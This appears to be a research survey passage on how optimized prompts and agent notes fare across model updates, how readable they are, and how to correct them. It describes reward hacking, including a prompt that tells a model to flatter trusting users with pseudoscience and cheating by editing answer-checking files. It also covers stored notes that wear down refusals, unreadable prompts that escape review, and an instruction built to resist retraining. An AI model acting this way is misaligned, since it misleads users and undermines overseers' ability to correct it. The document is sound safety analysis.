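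This prompt still differs from a tuned prompt or a playbook. The oldest model wrote its questions from the search query, without testing them or learning from failures, and people wrote the rest. Nobody had the newer models write their own questions, so the regret from reusing the old ones is unknown.

The evidence on hand-written prompts shows that a fixed prompt can lose accuracy on a newer model version, that the best of several prompts can change, and that a stable average can hide many changed answers. None of this depends on who wrote the prompt. But the evidence can't show whether tuned prompts lose more or less accuracy than others. They might lose more because a search favors wordings that happen to suit the source version, and that advantage may disappear with the next one. They might also lose less, since they tend to spell out more rules, and stated requirements survived updates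 better than unstated ones. Testing this would require tuning a prompt on one version, running it and the seed prompt on the next two versions, and tuning a new prompt on each of those versions for comparison.

### Compiling again

Re-deriving a prompt means using the same examples and scoring rule to produce a new prompt for a new model. An operator who has kept both doesn't need to predict how the old prompt will perform after a model update. In DSPy, the developer keeps the program, the examples and the metric, changes the model and compiles again.

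1. Run the old prompt and the seed prompt on the new model, using test examples that no search has used.
2. Run the optimizer with the new model on the training and validation examples.
3. Run the resulting prompt on the same test examples and compare it with the old one, both on average and question by question.
4. Keep the better prompt, which may be the old one.

The question-by-question comparison matters here too, because a new prompt can get questions wrong that the old one got right. Mitra and Mahmud count these changes between successive revisions of a prompt and call the total "churn". A higher average score isn't enough to decide which prompt to keep if some categories of answers, such as refusals of unsafe requests, matter more than others.

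The scoring rule also has to stay the same, which is harder when another language model does the scoring. Suppose a metric used UMBRELA with GPT-4o Mini, and the provider replaced that model with GPT-5 Mini. The metric's text would be unchanged, but its agreement with people would fall by 20 points, and the optimizer would be tuning toward a different target. The operator would need to check the scoring model against human judgments before compiling anything.

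The search can cost a few dollars, as in the chess study, or several hundred, as in Oved and colleagues' most expensive case. An operator with hundreds of prompts pays that cost for each prompt at every model update. Labeled examples can cost far more, but they can be reused for the next model.

It is less clear whether to start the search from the old prompt or from the seed. Li and colleagues adapted an old prompt by showing the proposer examples that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. They ran pairwise comparisons over 17 reasoning tasks. When each search returned its last prompt, adapted prompts won 50.0% and prompts tuned from scratch on the new model won 55.9%. When each returned the prompt with the best training score, adaptation had the highest win rate, at 67.6%. Each win rate rests on only 34 comparisons, so neither starting point has a dependable lead. Adaptation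 also needs the old model's answers, which is another reason to save them before that model is retired.

### PromptBridge: learning how one model's prompts differ from another's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, try to avoid a separate search for every prompt. They first measure how much performance is lost when a prompt is reused directly on another model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a prompt tuned for GPT-4o scored 92.27% on o3, a newer OpenAI model, while o3's own prompt scored 98.37%. This gap, or regret, is 6.1 points, about ten problems. The regret was 10.8 points when GPT-5's best prompt was used on Llama 3.1 70B, and 2.4 points when Llama's best prompt was used on GPT-5.

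Wang and colleagues call this loss "model drifting" and describe it as common and severe. But they measure only regret, so a prompt that falls 6 points short may still be much better than the seed.

PromptBridge works in two stages. In the first, an optimizer tunes one prompt for the old model and one for the new model on each of a few calibration tasks. A strong language model then reads each pair of prompts and summarizes how they differ, for example in structure or style. In the second stage, a language model receives that summary and an old prompt for another task, and rewrites the prompt to suit the new model. This stage needs no examples or scores for that task.

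With $m$ calibration tasks and $k$ prompts to move, PromptBridge takes about $2m$ searches plus one rewriting call per prompt, while re-deriving every prompt takes $k$ searches. An operator with 10 calibration tasks and 200 prompts would run about 20 searches instead of 200. With only 15 prompts to move, re-deriving each one would take fewer searches, 15 instead of about 20.

Wang and colleagues report that their transfers to o3 improved on direct reuse by 27.39% on SWE-Bench (software repairs) and 39.44% on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). If these are relative gains, they may be smaller than they sound, since a rise from 20% to about 25.5% of tasks solved would be a 27% improvement.

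PromptBridge assumes that two models' prompts differ in the same way from task to task. This is plausible for things like a model's tool-call format, but less so for the facts and exceptions that GEPA collects, which depend on the task. PromptBridge can rewrite a prompt without test examples, but checking whether the rewritten prompt is better requires them.

### Amazon's prompt translation

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) decide in advance what to keep and what to change by dividing a prompt into three parts. The semantic part defines the task, for example what counts as a product's color. The structural part specifies the output, such as the fields of a JSON record and what to enter when information is missing. The interface part covers a provider's conventions, such as the chat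 format and the role given to the system prompt.

Their program copies the semantic part unchanged and searches for new versions of the other two. It rejects any prompt whose output breaks the required schema, can't be parsed or violates a policy. Among the rest, it favors prompts with high accuracy and a low risk score, which rises when outputs vary between repeated runs. A search can make up to 60 attempts, but most settle within 8 to 13. The operator keeps the existing prompt if the new one does worse on validation data by more than a small margin.

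Venkataraman and colleagues tested this by having models extract attributes such as size and color from a catalog of 128,000 labeled products. The table shows F1 scores for the unchanged old prompt, for translated prompts and, where available, for prompts that experts rewrote by hand.

| Model | Old prompt | Translated, text only | Expert, text only | Translated, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
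| Nova Lite | 75.05 | 76.50 | 76.61 | 77.25 |
| Nova Pro | 74.84 | 76.28 | – | 77.73 |
| Nova Premier | 77.47 | 77.94 | 77.38 | 79.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70 | 78.26 | – | 79.08 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.92 | 77.49 | – | 78.04 |

With text alone, translation added 0.5 to 1.5 points. The larger gains in the last column come partly from the product photographs, which gave the models information that runs with the old prompt didn't have.

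Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that semantic directives transfer reliably, while output schemas and provider formatting need adapting. The results are compatible with this but don't test it, because the program never changed the semantic directives. The experts' results offer some support, since the experts were presumably free to rewrite everything and still did no better than the program. But the old prompt lost so little performance when left unchanged that formatting can't have been a serious problem for these models either.

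On tasks that leave more room for interpretation, an update may change how a model interprets an instruction. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the errors that newer Gemini models introduced under fixed prompts. With UMBRELA, only 4.6% were formatting failures, while 31.3% came from giving too much weight to one aspect of a passage and 13.9% from applying the criteria too strictly. With EXAM, a third came from too strict a threshold for relevance. The percentages are rough, because a Gemini model classified its own family's errors and people checked only 50 of the classifications. But new formatting wouldn't fix a model that interprets "relevant" more strictly than its predecessor did.

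Automated translation mainly saved labor. Venkataraman and colleagues put manual rewriting at 60 person-days per model and automated translation at two, with the automated process taking one to six days from start to finish. The manual figure is the same for all five models, so it is probably an estimate. Running costs rose on both Claude models, where the translated text prompt cost 16.2 cents per product instead of 5.1, for a gain of about half a point. Over 128,000 products, that adds about $14,000.

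### When only the notes remain

Agents' own notes are harder to re-derive, because the agent often saves a rule without the traces that led to it. A playbook may contain the rules "Keep requesting pages until the app returns an empty one" and "Check the total twice before reporting it". The first describes the app, so it will hold for any model. The second may only compensate for an old model's poor arithmetic, in which case a newer model that follows it will waste time. Without the original traces, the operator can only guess which rules describe the app and which compensate for an old model's weaknesses.

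The new model can rewrite such a file in its own style but, as in Goyal and Ray's tests, it can't restore what the old model left out unless it has the original history. Translating the file with a method like PromptBridge has the same limit and also requires calibration tasks that someone can score.

If the tasks and the environment still exist, the new model can start with an empty file and learn again from its own runs. ACE's procedure, for example, would work with a different model as long as running the code still shows whether a step succeeded. The model can't use this method to recover facts that a user mentioned once or lessons from a system that has since changed. An operator who expects to change models therefore needs to store the finished notes along with the task, the trace, the result, and the version of the model that wrote each entry.

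## Whether reading the text reveals the policy

An operator deciding what to do with an old prompt can at least read it, whereas nobody can read a change in a model's weights that way. If the prompt contains a bad rule, someone can in principle find and delete it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a study from MATS (a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors), Biddulph and Carroll propose prompt optimization as a way to make learned strategies easier to monitor and edit. Agrawal and colleagues also value the interpretability of language, but mainly because an optimizer can learn more from it than from a score.

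For the idea to work, the text has to describe what the system does, and deleting the description has to stop the behavior.

### Prompts that describe an exploit

Biddulph and Carroll tested this on reward hacking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defines reward hacking as a model in reinforcement learning exploiting a flaw in its reward function, getting the reward without learning the intended behavior. For example, a coding model might change the tests instead of fixing the program.

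After such training, the strategy is in the weights. Developers can look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but some models answer without writing any. A simple decision may never appear in the reasoning, and a strategy for rare cases won't appear until such a case comes up. Biddulph and Carroll therefore compared chains of thought with optimized prompts in three environments whose reward functions they had deliberately made exploitable.

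| Environment | Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint toward a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to users with false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically, and correcting skeptical users |
| Word Chain | Chains such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, followed by a critique of the model's own chain | Claiming that the chain has no flaws, because a grading model reads the critique |

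In each of three environments, Biddulph and Carroll trained models with reinforcement learning and separately used GEPA to optimize a system prompt, so any exploit that GEPA found had to be written into the prompt. They then took prompts and trained models with similar hacking rates and checked whether the prompt described the exploit and whether the trained model's chain of thought mentioned it. In every environment, most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently.

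One GEPA prompt for Targeted Sycophancy states the whole procedure, starting with an instruction to search the model's memories of the user for signs of trust or skepticism. If the user consults doctors or lawyers and double-checks advice, the model should call the user's suspicion a delusion or a stress reaction. If the user follows advice without review, it should confirm the suspicion and cite hidden surveillance or quantum technology. In the prompt's examples, the answer to a skeptical user says there is no evidence of tracking devices in the tiles, while the answer to a trusting user calls industrial surveillance "a documented reality". In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the reasoning only sometimes stated that the model didn't believe the user, and very rarely mentioned that the user's trust affected the answer.

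Biddulph and Carroll chose environments that favor the prompts, because a model can hack in them without reasoning about it first. They note that hacking in coding tasks usually takes planning, which tends to show up in the chain of thought. The two checks also differ because a prompt needs to describe the exploit only once, while a model has to mention it in every answer. This is a practical advantage of prompts, though, since a reviewer can read a single prompt before anyone uses the system.

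The prompts also revealed details of the reward functions. In Targeted Sycophancy, the prompts often told the model to refer skeptical users to mental health professionals, because the reward function required the model to suggest talking to a human. A developer could use these details to fix an environment before training a model in it. In Word Chain, for example, the developer could remove the critique before passing the answer to the grader.

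### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model remove the instructions that described hacking and keep the rest, a step they call sanitization. In general, hacking became less frequent and the reward from the flawed function fell. The true reward, which measures what the designers wanted, rose. The optimized prompts therefore contained useful advice as well as exploits, and the language model could separate the two.

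A shortened version of the sycophancy prompt illustrates this. It instructs the model to say that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology or stress, and recommend professional help such as therapy. This works in an environment where every user has a false or speculative idea. Elsewhere, the same text could lead a model to dismiss a well-founded suspicion as stress. A rise in the true reward shows only that the edited prompt works better in that environment.

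In a few cases, some hacking continued after the editing model deleted the main description of the exploit. One cause was an example of the behavior left in the prompt. Another, in Hinted MMLU, was the line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Some hints in that environment are fake grading scripts, and this line made the model copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

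The jargon line looks like a harmless style rule, and a nearly identical one appears under tone in the full sycophancy prompt. Biddulph and Carroll's automatic method for shortening prompts, which cuts parts that don't contribute to the reward, removed the line in the full prompt. That line apparently added nothing to the reward when the whole procedure was present, but similar wording could bring back some of the behavior when the procedure was absent. A person might have noticed that the jargon was odd, as Biddulph and Carroll suggest, but its effect is hard to predict from the text.

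A prompt may also leave out an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the user's message asked for a critique with "a ruthlessly critical eye", but even before optimization the model often wrote none, so the optimized prompt didn't need to mention the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll changed the message to demand as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, so that the exploit would have to be learned. They suggest that testing whether a real environment encourages hacking may require a model that doesn't already hack.

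Reinforcement learning still earned more reward than any optimized prompt in two of the three environments. Giving GEPA sample answers from the trained model narrowed the gap, even without that model's chain of thought. A developer could use this to turn part of what a trained model has learned into readable text. But if the trained model still earns more reward, the text probably leaves out some of what the model learned. Even equal rewards wouldn't prove that the trained model and the prompted model behave alike on every input.

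### Unreadable prompts that work

GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them; the score does not require readability. Earlier optimizers that searched over individual tokens often produced nonsense. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes prompts of two or five tokens for a frozen model. One prompt for rewriting reviews in a different tone was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When RoBERTa-large, an early language model, labeled film-review sentences as positive or negative, it reached 92.5% accuracy with the five-token prompts and 82.8% with a hand-written prompt.

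Making the prompts readable lowered their performance. When Deng and colleagues restricted the search to more fluent text, it typically produced prompts like "I love my life (", and the score for how well rewritten reviews kept their original content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The unreadable prompts also worked on other models, although those found with larger models did much worse on smaller ones.

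Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from ordinary prompts and looked for unreadable ones with the same effect. For each original prompt $p^*$, they generated 100 outputs from Vicuna-7B, an open model. They then searched for a prompt $p$ that made those outputs as probable as possible, swapping tokens with the help of the model's gradients. They measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

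$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid p^*)} \left[ \log P_\theta(y \mid p^*) - \log P_\theta(y \mid p) \right]$$

This is the average drop in an output's log-probability when $p$ replaces $p^*$, and it is zero only if the two prompts give every output the same probability. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. From the same outputs, GPT-4 produced "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. If the logarithms are natural, an output of the original prompt is typically about 40 times less probable under the prompt the search found, and more than 200 million times less probable under GPT-4's prompt. These ratios are large because the ratios for each token multiply across the whole answer.

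The soil example is partly readable, however. It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's version leaves out the number, which may be one reason it matches the original less well. Still, when the search started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on that guess for 92 of 100 prompts. Replacing random tokens also degraded the twins more than it did the original prompts, so the strange tokens seem to matter as well.

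Many twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged the answers and gave top marks to those for 75 of the 100 twins on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. It only checked whether the answer fit the original prompt, and recognizable words in the twin may often have been enough to produce such an answer. Melamed and colleagues also found that twins transferred well from larger models to smaller ones in the same family but less well from smaller to larger, the opposite of what Deng and colleagues found.

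These experiments show that a prompt can control a model without making sense to people. All of the models tested are now old, however, so the experiments don't show how well such prompts work on models from 2026.

Biddulph and Carroll don't expect GEPA to produce such prompts unless someone trains the proposer to write them, but they also suggest using reinforcement learning to improve the proposer. The prompt-writing network in *RLPROMPT* was a small frozen language model with one trained layer, and rewarding it only for the score was enough to make it produce nonsense. A modern proposer might keep writing clearly if it were rewarded the same way, but its developers would have to check.

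A readable prompt may also explain very little. OPRO's "The correlation is present" beat the standard hand-written prompt on a small Llama model, but a reader could not use it to predict what the model would do.

### An instruction in the wrong place

Readers can also miss an instruction because it isn't where they expect it to be. *APO-DD* uses a version of GEPA to help a model sort a busy group chat into separate conversations. The optimizer can change two parts of the prompt, one that explains the task and one that determines how the messages appear. When the proposer edited the second part, its instructions were to change only the presentation, without adding task instructions or inferred information.

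The best chat format included some misplaced instructions anyway, such as one to consider links in meaning and not just whether the speakers matched. With this format, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 68.7 on the main dataset, compared with 57.5 for the best hand-refined prompt. The format was also the best on two other datasets. It contained other changes too, such as lists of participants and labels for messages the model could not select. *APO-DD* didn't test the misplaced instructions separately, so their share of the gain is unknown.

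The method checked only the score, and advice about meaning could raise it, so a format that broke the rule could still be selected. Nothing suggests that the proposer was trying to hide the instructions. But a second model call had turned the format into a program that arranges each new chat, and part of the policy was in that program's output, where someone who reviewed only the task instructions would have missed it. A review therefore has to cover the complete input that reaches the model, including text that code adds.

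### How much text a model needs

A long prompt can also contain text that has no effect. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, measured this with delta debugging, a method for finding the smallest input that triggers a bug. Their 1,749-character prompt included worked examples of turning programming requests into logical formulas.

1. The program divides the prompt into pieces and tries each piece alone, then tries the prompt with each piece removed.
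2. If a shorter version still gives the same formulas for two test inquiries, the program checks it again and keeps it.
3. If no cut works, the program divides the prompt into smaller pieces and repeats the process.
4. It stops when it can't remove any single remaining piece without changing the result.

Across six open models and two temperature settings, the program removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. The cuts ranged from 38.4% for Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Labels such as "P1" and the text of the constraints survived more often than explanations of how the examples related to each other.

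In one printed case, the program removed the description of the model's role, the request to follow the format strictly, and all the rules after the examples. A reader of the full prompt would probably have thought these were the important instructions. The bare structure of the examples was enough for that model and those two inquiries.

Alfageeh and colleagues then ran each shortened prompt on the other five models. The table shows four of the sources at temperature zero.

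| Source model | Characters removed | Tokens left, about | Average accuracy on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 29 | 43% or 49% (the paper gives both) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.4% | 63 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.5% | 90 | 96.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.4% | 153 | 88.8% |

Of the 30 transfers at this temperature, 22 gave usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. Counting the other eight as zero lowers the average to 57%. The shortest prompts transferred worst, although Mistral's prompt did slightly worse than Gemma's despite being much longer. At a temperature of 0.5, Qwen2.5 32B kept about 97 tokens instead of 63, and its prompt averaged 93.4% on the other models instead of zero.

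A likely reason is that the source model could fill in what the program had cut and the other models could not. Text that is redundant for one model may therefore be essential for another. The study covers only human-written examples and two inquiries, so it doesn't show how much of a GEPA prompt or an agent's playbook could be cut, or which of the deleted instructions would matter for a different request.

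### What the weights add

A prompt determines behavior only together with a model, even when every sentence in it is clear and has an effect. The experiments on unstated requirements and on ANLI showed that models often do things their prompts leave out, and that the same prompt can change different answers in different models. A reader could not predict either result from the prompt alone.

The behavior can also contradict the text. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites earlier work in which models kept hacking their rewards even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. A reviewer who relied on that prohibition would wrongly conclude that the models didn't cheat. In the paper's own coding experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a hacking rate of 49.8% with the system prompt used in training.

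In other cases, the text triggers behavior that the weights have learned. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models have to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can cheat by changing the file that checks the answer. Two Qwen models were told about this loophole during training and cheated nearly every time. Without the instruction at test time, they almost never did. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the behavior is "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". The test shows that frequent cheating on these tasks depended on the instruction, but training had changed the weights, and some other wording might trigger the same behavior.

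### What a deletion test can show

A deletion test runs a system with and without a piece of text, using the same model, inputs and settings. If hacking falls without the text by more than chance would explain, the text was contributing to it. This is stronger evidence than reading, since a reader's guess about a sentence can be very wrong, as the jargon line shows. Deletion also shortens the prompt, so replacing the text with a placebo of the same length, as in the playbook experiments, gives a cleaner comparison.

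Testing one line at a time can miss lines that back each other up. The rates below are invented but follow the pattern of the sycophancy prompt.

| Text in the prompt | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Description of the exploit and jargon line | 80% |
| Description only | 80% |
| Jargon line only | 30% |
| Neither | 5% |

Deleting the jargon line from the full prompt changes nothing, but once the description is removed, the same line raises the rate from 5% to 30%. Testing every combination of lines would reveal this interaction, but a prompt with 30 lines has more than a billion combinations. Delta debugging avoids testing them all by stopping at one version that works. Other versions that share little text with it may work just as well, so the removed text is not necessarily inactive.

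Removing the whole prompt, or returning to the seed prompt, tests whether the behavior depends on the optimized text. If the behavior continues, as it did in the early version of Word Chain, the model doesn't need the text to produce it. If the behavior stops, the text was necessary in that setting, but the model may still be capable of the behavior. Stopping the behavior this way also doesn't show whether the next optimization run would put the same rule back.

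A deletion test's result applies only to the inputs tested. Suppose a harmful instruction takes effect in one out of every 1,000 conversations. A random test of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of including none of these, so deleting the instruction would usually appear to make no difference. A reader could still find the instruction if the prompt states it openly. Reading works best for rules like this, which the text states but which rarely apply. Deletion tests can catch common effects that the text never mentions, but both methods would probably miss a rare effect that the text doesn't mention.

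## Correcting behavior when part of it is stored outside the weights

Developers can correct a system by deleting a sentence from its prompt or by retraining the model, which changes the weights but leaves the prompt as it was.

Researchers at MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, introduced the term "corrigible" in a 2015 workshop paper. They defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though a rational agent has reasons by default to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. They analyzed several designs for an agent that lets people switch it off, but none met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

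Retraining seems to offer a way around this problem, since developers who can change the weights whenever they like may not need the system's cooperation. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a similar argument in *AI is easy to control*, and Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Running a training algorithm on a network is inexpensive, and developers can inspect and alter every number in it. One objection is that training only tests behavior on the examples it uses, and many policies can produce the same behavior on those examples but differ elsewhere.

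A separate objection is that retraining doesn't change stored text. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) points out that earlier work treated the weights as the only part of an agent that changes, while current agents also change their workflows, skill files and memories. Arbital, a website about AI alignment, had already extended corrigibility to such cases, describing a corrigible agent as one that keeps the larger system correctable even when it moves part of its thinking to external systems.

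Corrigibility can also be stored in the prompt. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, and reports that language models behaved corrigibly when it was applied through the prompt. In a system built this way, anyone or anything that rewrites the prompt could remove the corrigibility.

### Four ways to correct an agent

Suppose a shop's customer service agent offers refunds that nobody asked for. Its weights make it eager to please, and its playbook contains the rule "Offer a refund as soon as a customer sounds unhappy." The agent writes the playbook itself, using customer ratings to decide what works.

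1. **Retrain only.** The developers train the model to stop offering unnecessary refunds, but the rule stays in the playbook. The new model reads it at the start of the next conversation and may go back to offering refunds. Training with the playbook loaded could teach the model to disregard this rule, though perhaps not the same rule in other words.
2. **Edit the text only.** The operator deletes the rule. The model is still eager to please and may offer refunds without it, much as models in the early version of Word Chain skipped the critique before any optimization.
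3. **Do both.** This removes both known causes. But the new weights and the edited playbook have never run together, so the operator still has to test the combination.
4. **Do both while the agent keeps writing.** Customers still give higher ratings when they get refunds, so the agent can learn the same rule again.

Retraining alone could make the problem worse if it makes the model better at following written instructions. How serious this is depends on how strongly stored text can push a model away from its trained behavior.

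### Notes that weaken safe behavior

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how stored strategies affected a coding agent's refusal of harmful requests. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and distilled strategies from its past attempts over three rounds of ordinary software tasks, while its weights stayed frozen. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its input. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

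This comparison can't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of a longer input. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. Its agents gathered notes from harmless tasks only, then received harmful tasks. As a control, the experimenters replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks on which the attack succeeded.

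| Model | No notes | With notes | Same length, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions raised the rate by at most 3 points, and the notes raised it by 5 to 16 points. The increase for Claude is small enough to be chance. But in a related experiment with a fixed set of notes, the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 points, so the overall pattern is probably not due to chance.

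Zhao and colleagues then read the cases where notes had made a safe response unsafe. They attribute most of them to a bias toward action, because notes from successful tasks describe how to get something done and not when to refuse. Giving GPT-4o more notes at once also made it less safe, although each note was harmless.

Part of the increase comes from greater ability, though. In 18% to 39% of the cases on household tasks, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Without notes, these agents had failed at the harmful task because their commands were badly formed, so their earlier "safe" behavior was partly incompetence. This distinction affects how to correct the agent. If it has become more willing to do harm, its refusals need to be restored, but if it has become more able, it may never have had reliable refusals.

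As the agents gained experience, attack success rose early and stayed above its starting level for every model. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. Notes about refusing harmful tasks helped, but they also made agents refuse harmless ones.

Shao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, instructing the coding agent to treat stored memories as references, not rules. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Retraining did not fully repair damage in the weights either. In another of their experiments, training on self-generated data had made a 7-billion-parameter model less safe. Extra safety training raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

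A developer who tests a retrained model with an empty memory would therefore get a misleadingly good result. The test has to include the files that the deployed agent loads.

### The same text on three models

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same stored text and measured how often each followed workplace rules under pressure. The text described an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and included three invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The test's 96 items were variations on 12 scenarios from regulated fields. In each item, the agent chose an option, and the experimenters then challenged its choice. Some items added pressure, such as an urgent deadline, a manager's wishes or an argument that the rule didn't apply.

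Each of the three models went through all 96 items five times in each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. The conditions were the full text, the full text again in a fresh session, no persona or memories, and the full text with an added instruction described below. The benchmark's rules for each scenario stayed in the prompt in every condition. The table shows how often the final choice followed the rules. The figures for GLM and DeepSeek without the text are calculated from the other two columns.

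| Model | Without persona and memories | With them | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0 | 93.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2 | 97.1 | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3 | 94.5 | +1.2 |

The text had a significant effect only on Gemma. It moved Gemma from last place to first, so the best model for the agent depended on whether the text was included.

With the text loaded, Gemma complied 3.3 points more often than GLM and 2.5 points more often than DeepSeek. Kang and colleagues count both differences as significant, but they are small. The larger one is about 16 runs out of 480. The evidence for the smaller one is weak, because its 95% interval starts at 0.1 points and isn't corrected for the number of comparisons. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, about as much as one model's compliance rate changed in a fresh session.

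Before each scenario, the experimenters also asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A separate model rated each answer's commitment to the rules from 1 to 5. Every answer scored 4 or 5, with or without the text, yet with the text loaded the three models broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. An operator who changes a model and then asks the agent whether it will comply would learn almost nothing from the answer. A question about a specific rule might reveal more, but the study didn't include one.

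Kang and colleagues also propose a test of whether the text or the model has more influence when an operator replaces model A with model B. Let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be the two compliance rates with the text, and $N_B$ the new model's rate without the persona and memories. The text dominates if

$$|C_B - C_A| < |C_B - N_B|$$

so that the new agent behaves more like the old agent than like its own model without the text. Otherwise, the model dominates. For a switch from GLM to Gemma, the two sides are 3.3 and 5.8, so the text dominates. For the reverse switch they are 3.3 and 0.2, so the model dominates.

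The test works poorly when two models already behave alike. Switching from GLM to DeepSeek gives differences of 0.7 and 1.2, which counts as the text dominating, even though the text had no significant effect on either model. Both differences are also small enough to be noise.

The last condition added an instruction telling the agent that its backend had recently changed but its values had not, and that it should return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. This might help an operator who wants an agent to stay the same, but after retraining meant to change the agent, it would work against the correction. The instruction had no significant effect on any of the three models, so it may be harmless in practice. However, the study tried only one version.

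This evidence about correction is indirect. The researchers wrote the text themselves, so it contained nothing an agent had learned, and they switched between models from different families instead of retraining one. Retraining a model to change one behavior might affect how it responds to its files much less than such a switch does, or it might affect this more if the files describe that behavior.

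### How a deleted rule comes back

The refund rule in the four cases is based on a pattern that Shao and colleagues observed. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

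Ten test requests are too few to measure the size of the change precisely, but the logs make its cause fairly clear. Deleting the record of that conversation would not remove the cause, because customers would still reward refunds. Suppose that one conversation in 100 ends with a high rating for an unjustified refund, and that one such rating is enough for the agent to learn the rule again. The chance that the rule has returned after $n$ conversations is

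$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 63% after 100 conversations and 95% after 300. These numbers are invented. Shao and colleagues didn't delete the record and let the agent continue, so the real rate of return is unknown.

A prompt optimizer can bring back a removed reward hack even more directly. Biddulph and Carroll's sanitized prompts generally earned less of the flawed reward. If someone restarted the optimizer from one of these prompts with the same reward function, any edit that restored the hack would tend to score higher, and the optimizer would keep it.

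*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent's memory clean-up can merge or discard a safety rule, which then stays lost unless a person restores it. This is plausible for a rule that slows the agent down or lowers its ratings, but it doesn't hold for all memories, since an agent can relearn anything its score rewards. An agent that keeps writing to its memory under an uncorrected score would then tend to recover its exploits but not its safety rules.

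The operator therefore has to correct the metric as well. In the refund example, that could mean counting only refunds that follow the shop's policy. Small differences between metrics can have large effects on safety. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an optimizer rewrote a system prompt for GPT-4.1 using only harmful requests as its examples. When the metric was a helpfulness score, the optimizer soon added instructions to put safety first, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 7% to at most 5% during the search. When the metric was a correctness score, the share rose from 8% to as high as 27%.

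The likely reason is that safe answers already scored somewhat higher on helpfulness, but not on correctness. In both cases, the nominal goal was a more useful assistant. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues also found that an attacker who tampers with an optimizer's feedback can steer it toward an unsafe prompt.

### Who can write to the file

A better metric removes the reward for a known bad rule, but the agent can still write other bad rules. The operator can reduce this risk by restricting write access. For example, the safety rules could go in a file that the agent can read but not change, and a person could approve additions to the playbook. But approval takes time, and an agent that can't update its notes gives up the kind of gains ACE made on AppWorld. A read-only file also offers little protection if the agent can write a conflicting rule in another file that it loads later.

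OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, gives its agents much more freedom. Its *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for a file that defines an agent's identity, describes the file as "yours to evolve" and instructs the agent to update it. The template also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change, but this safeguard is only a sentence in the same file, which the agent can edit.

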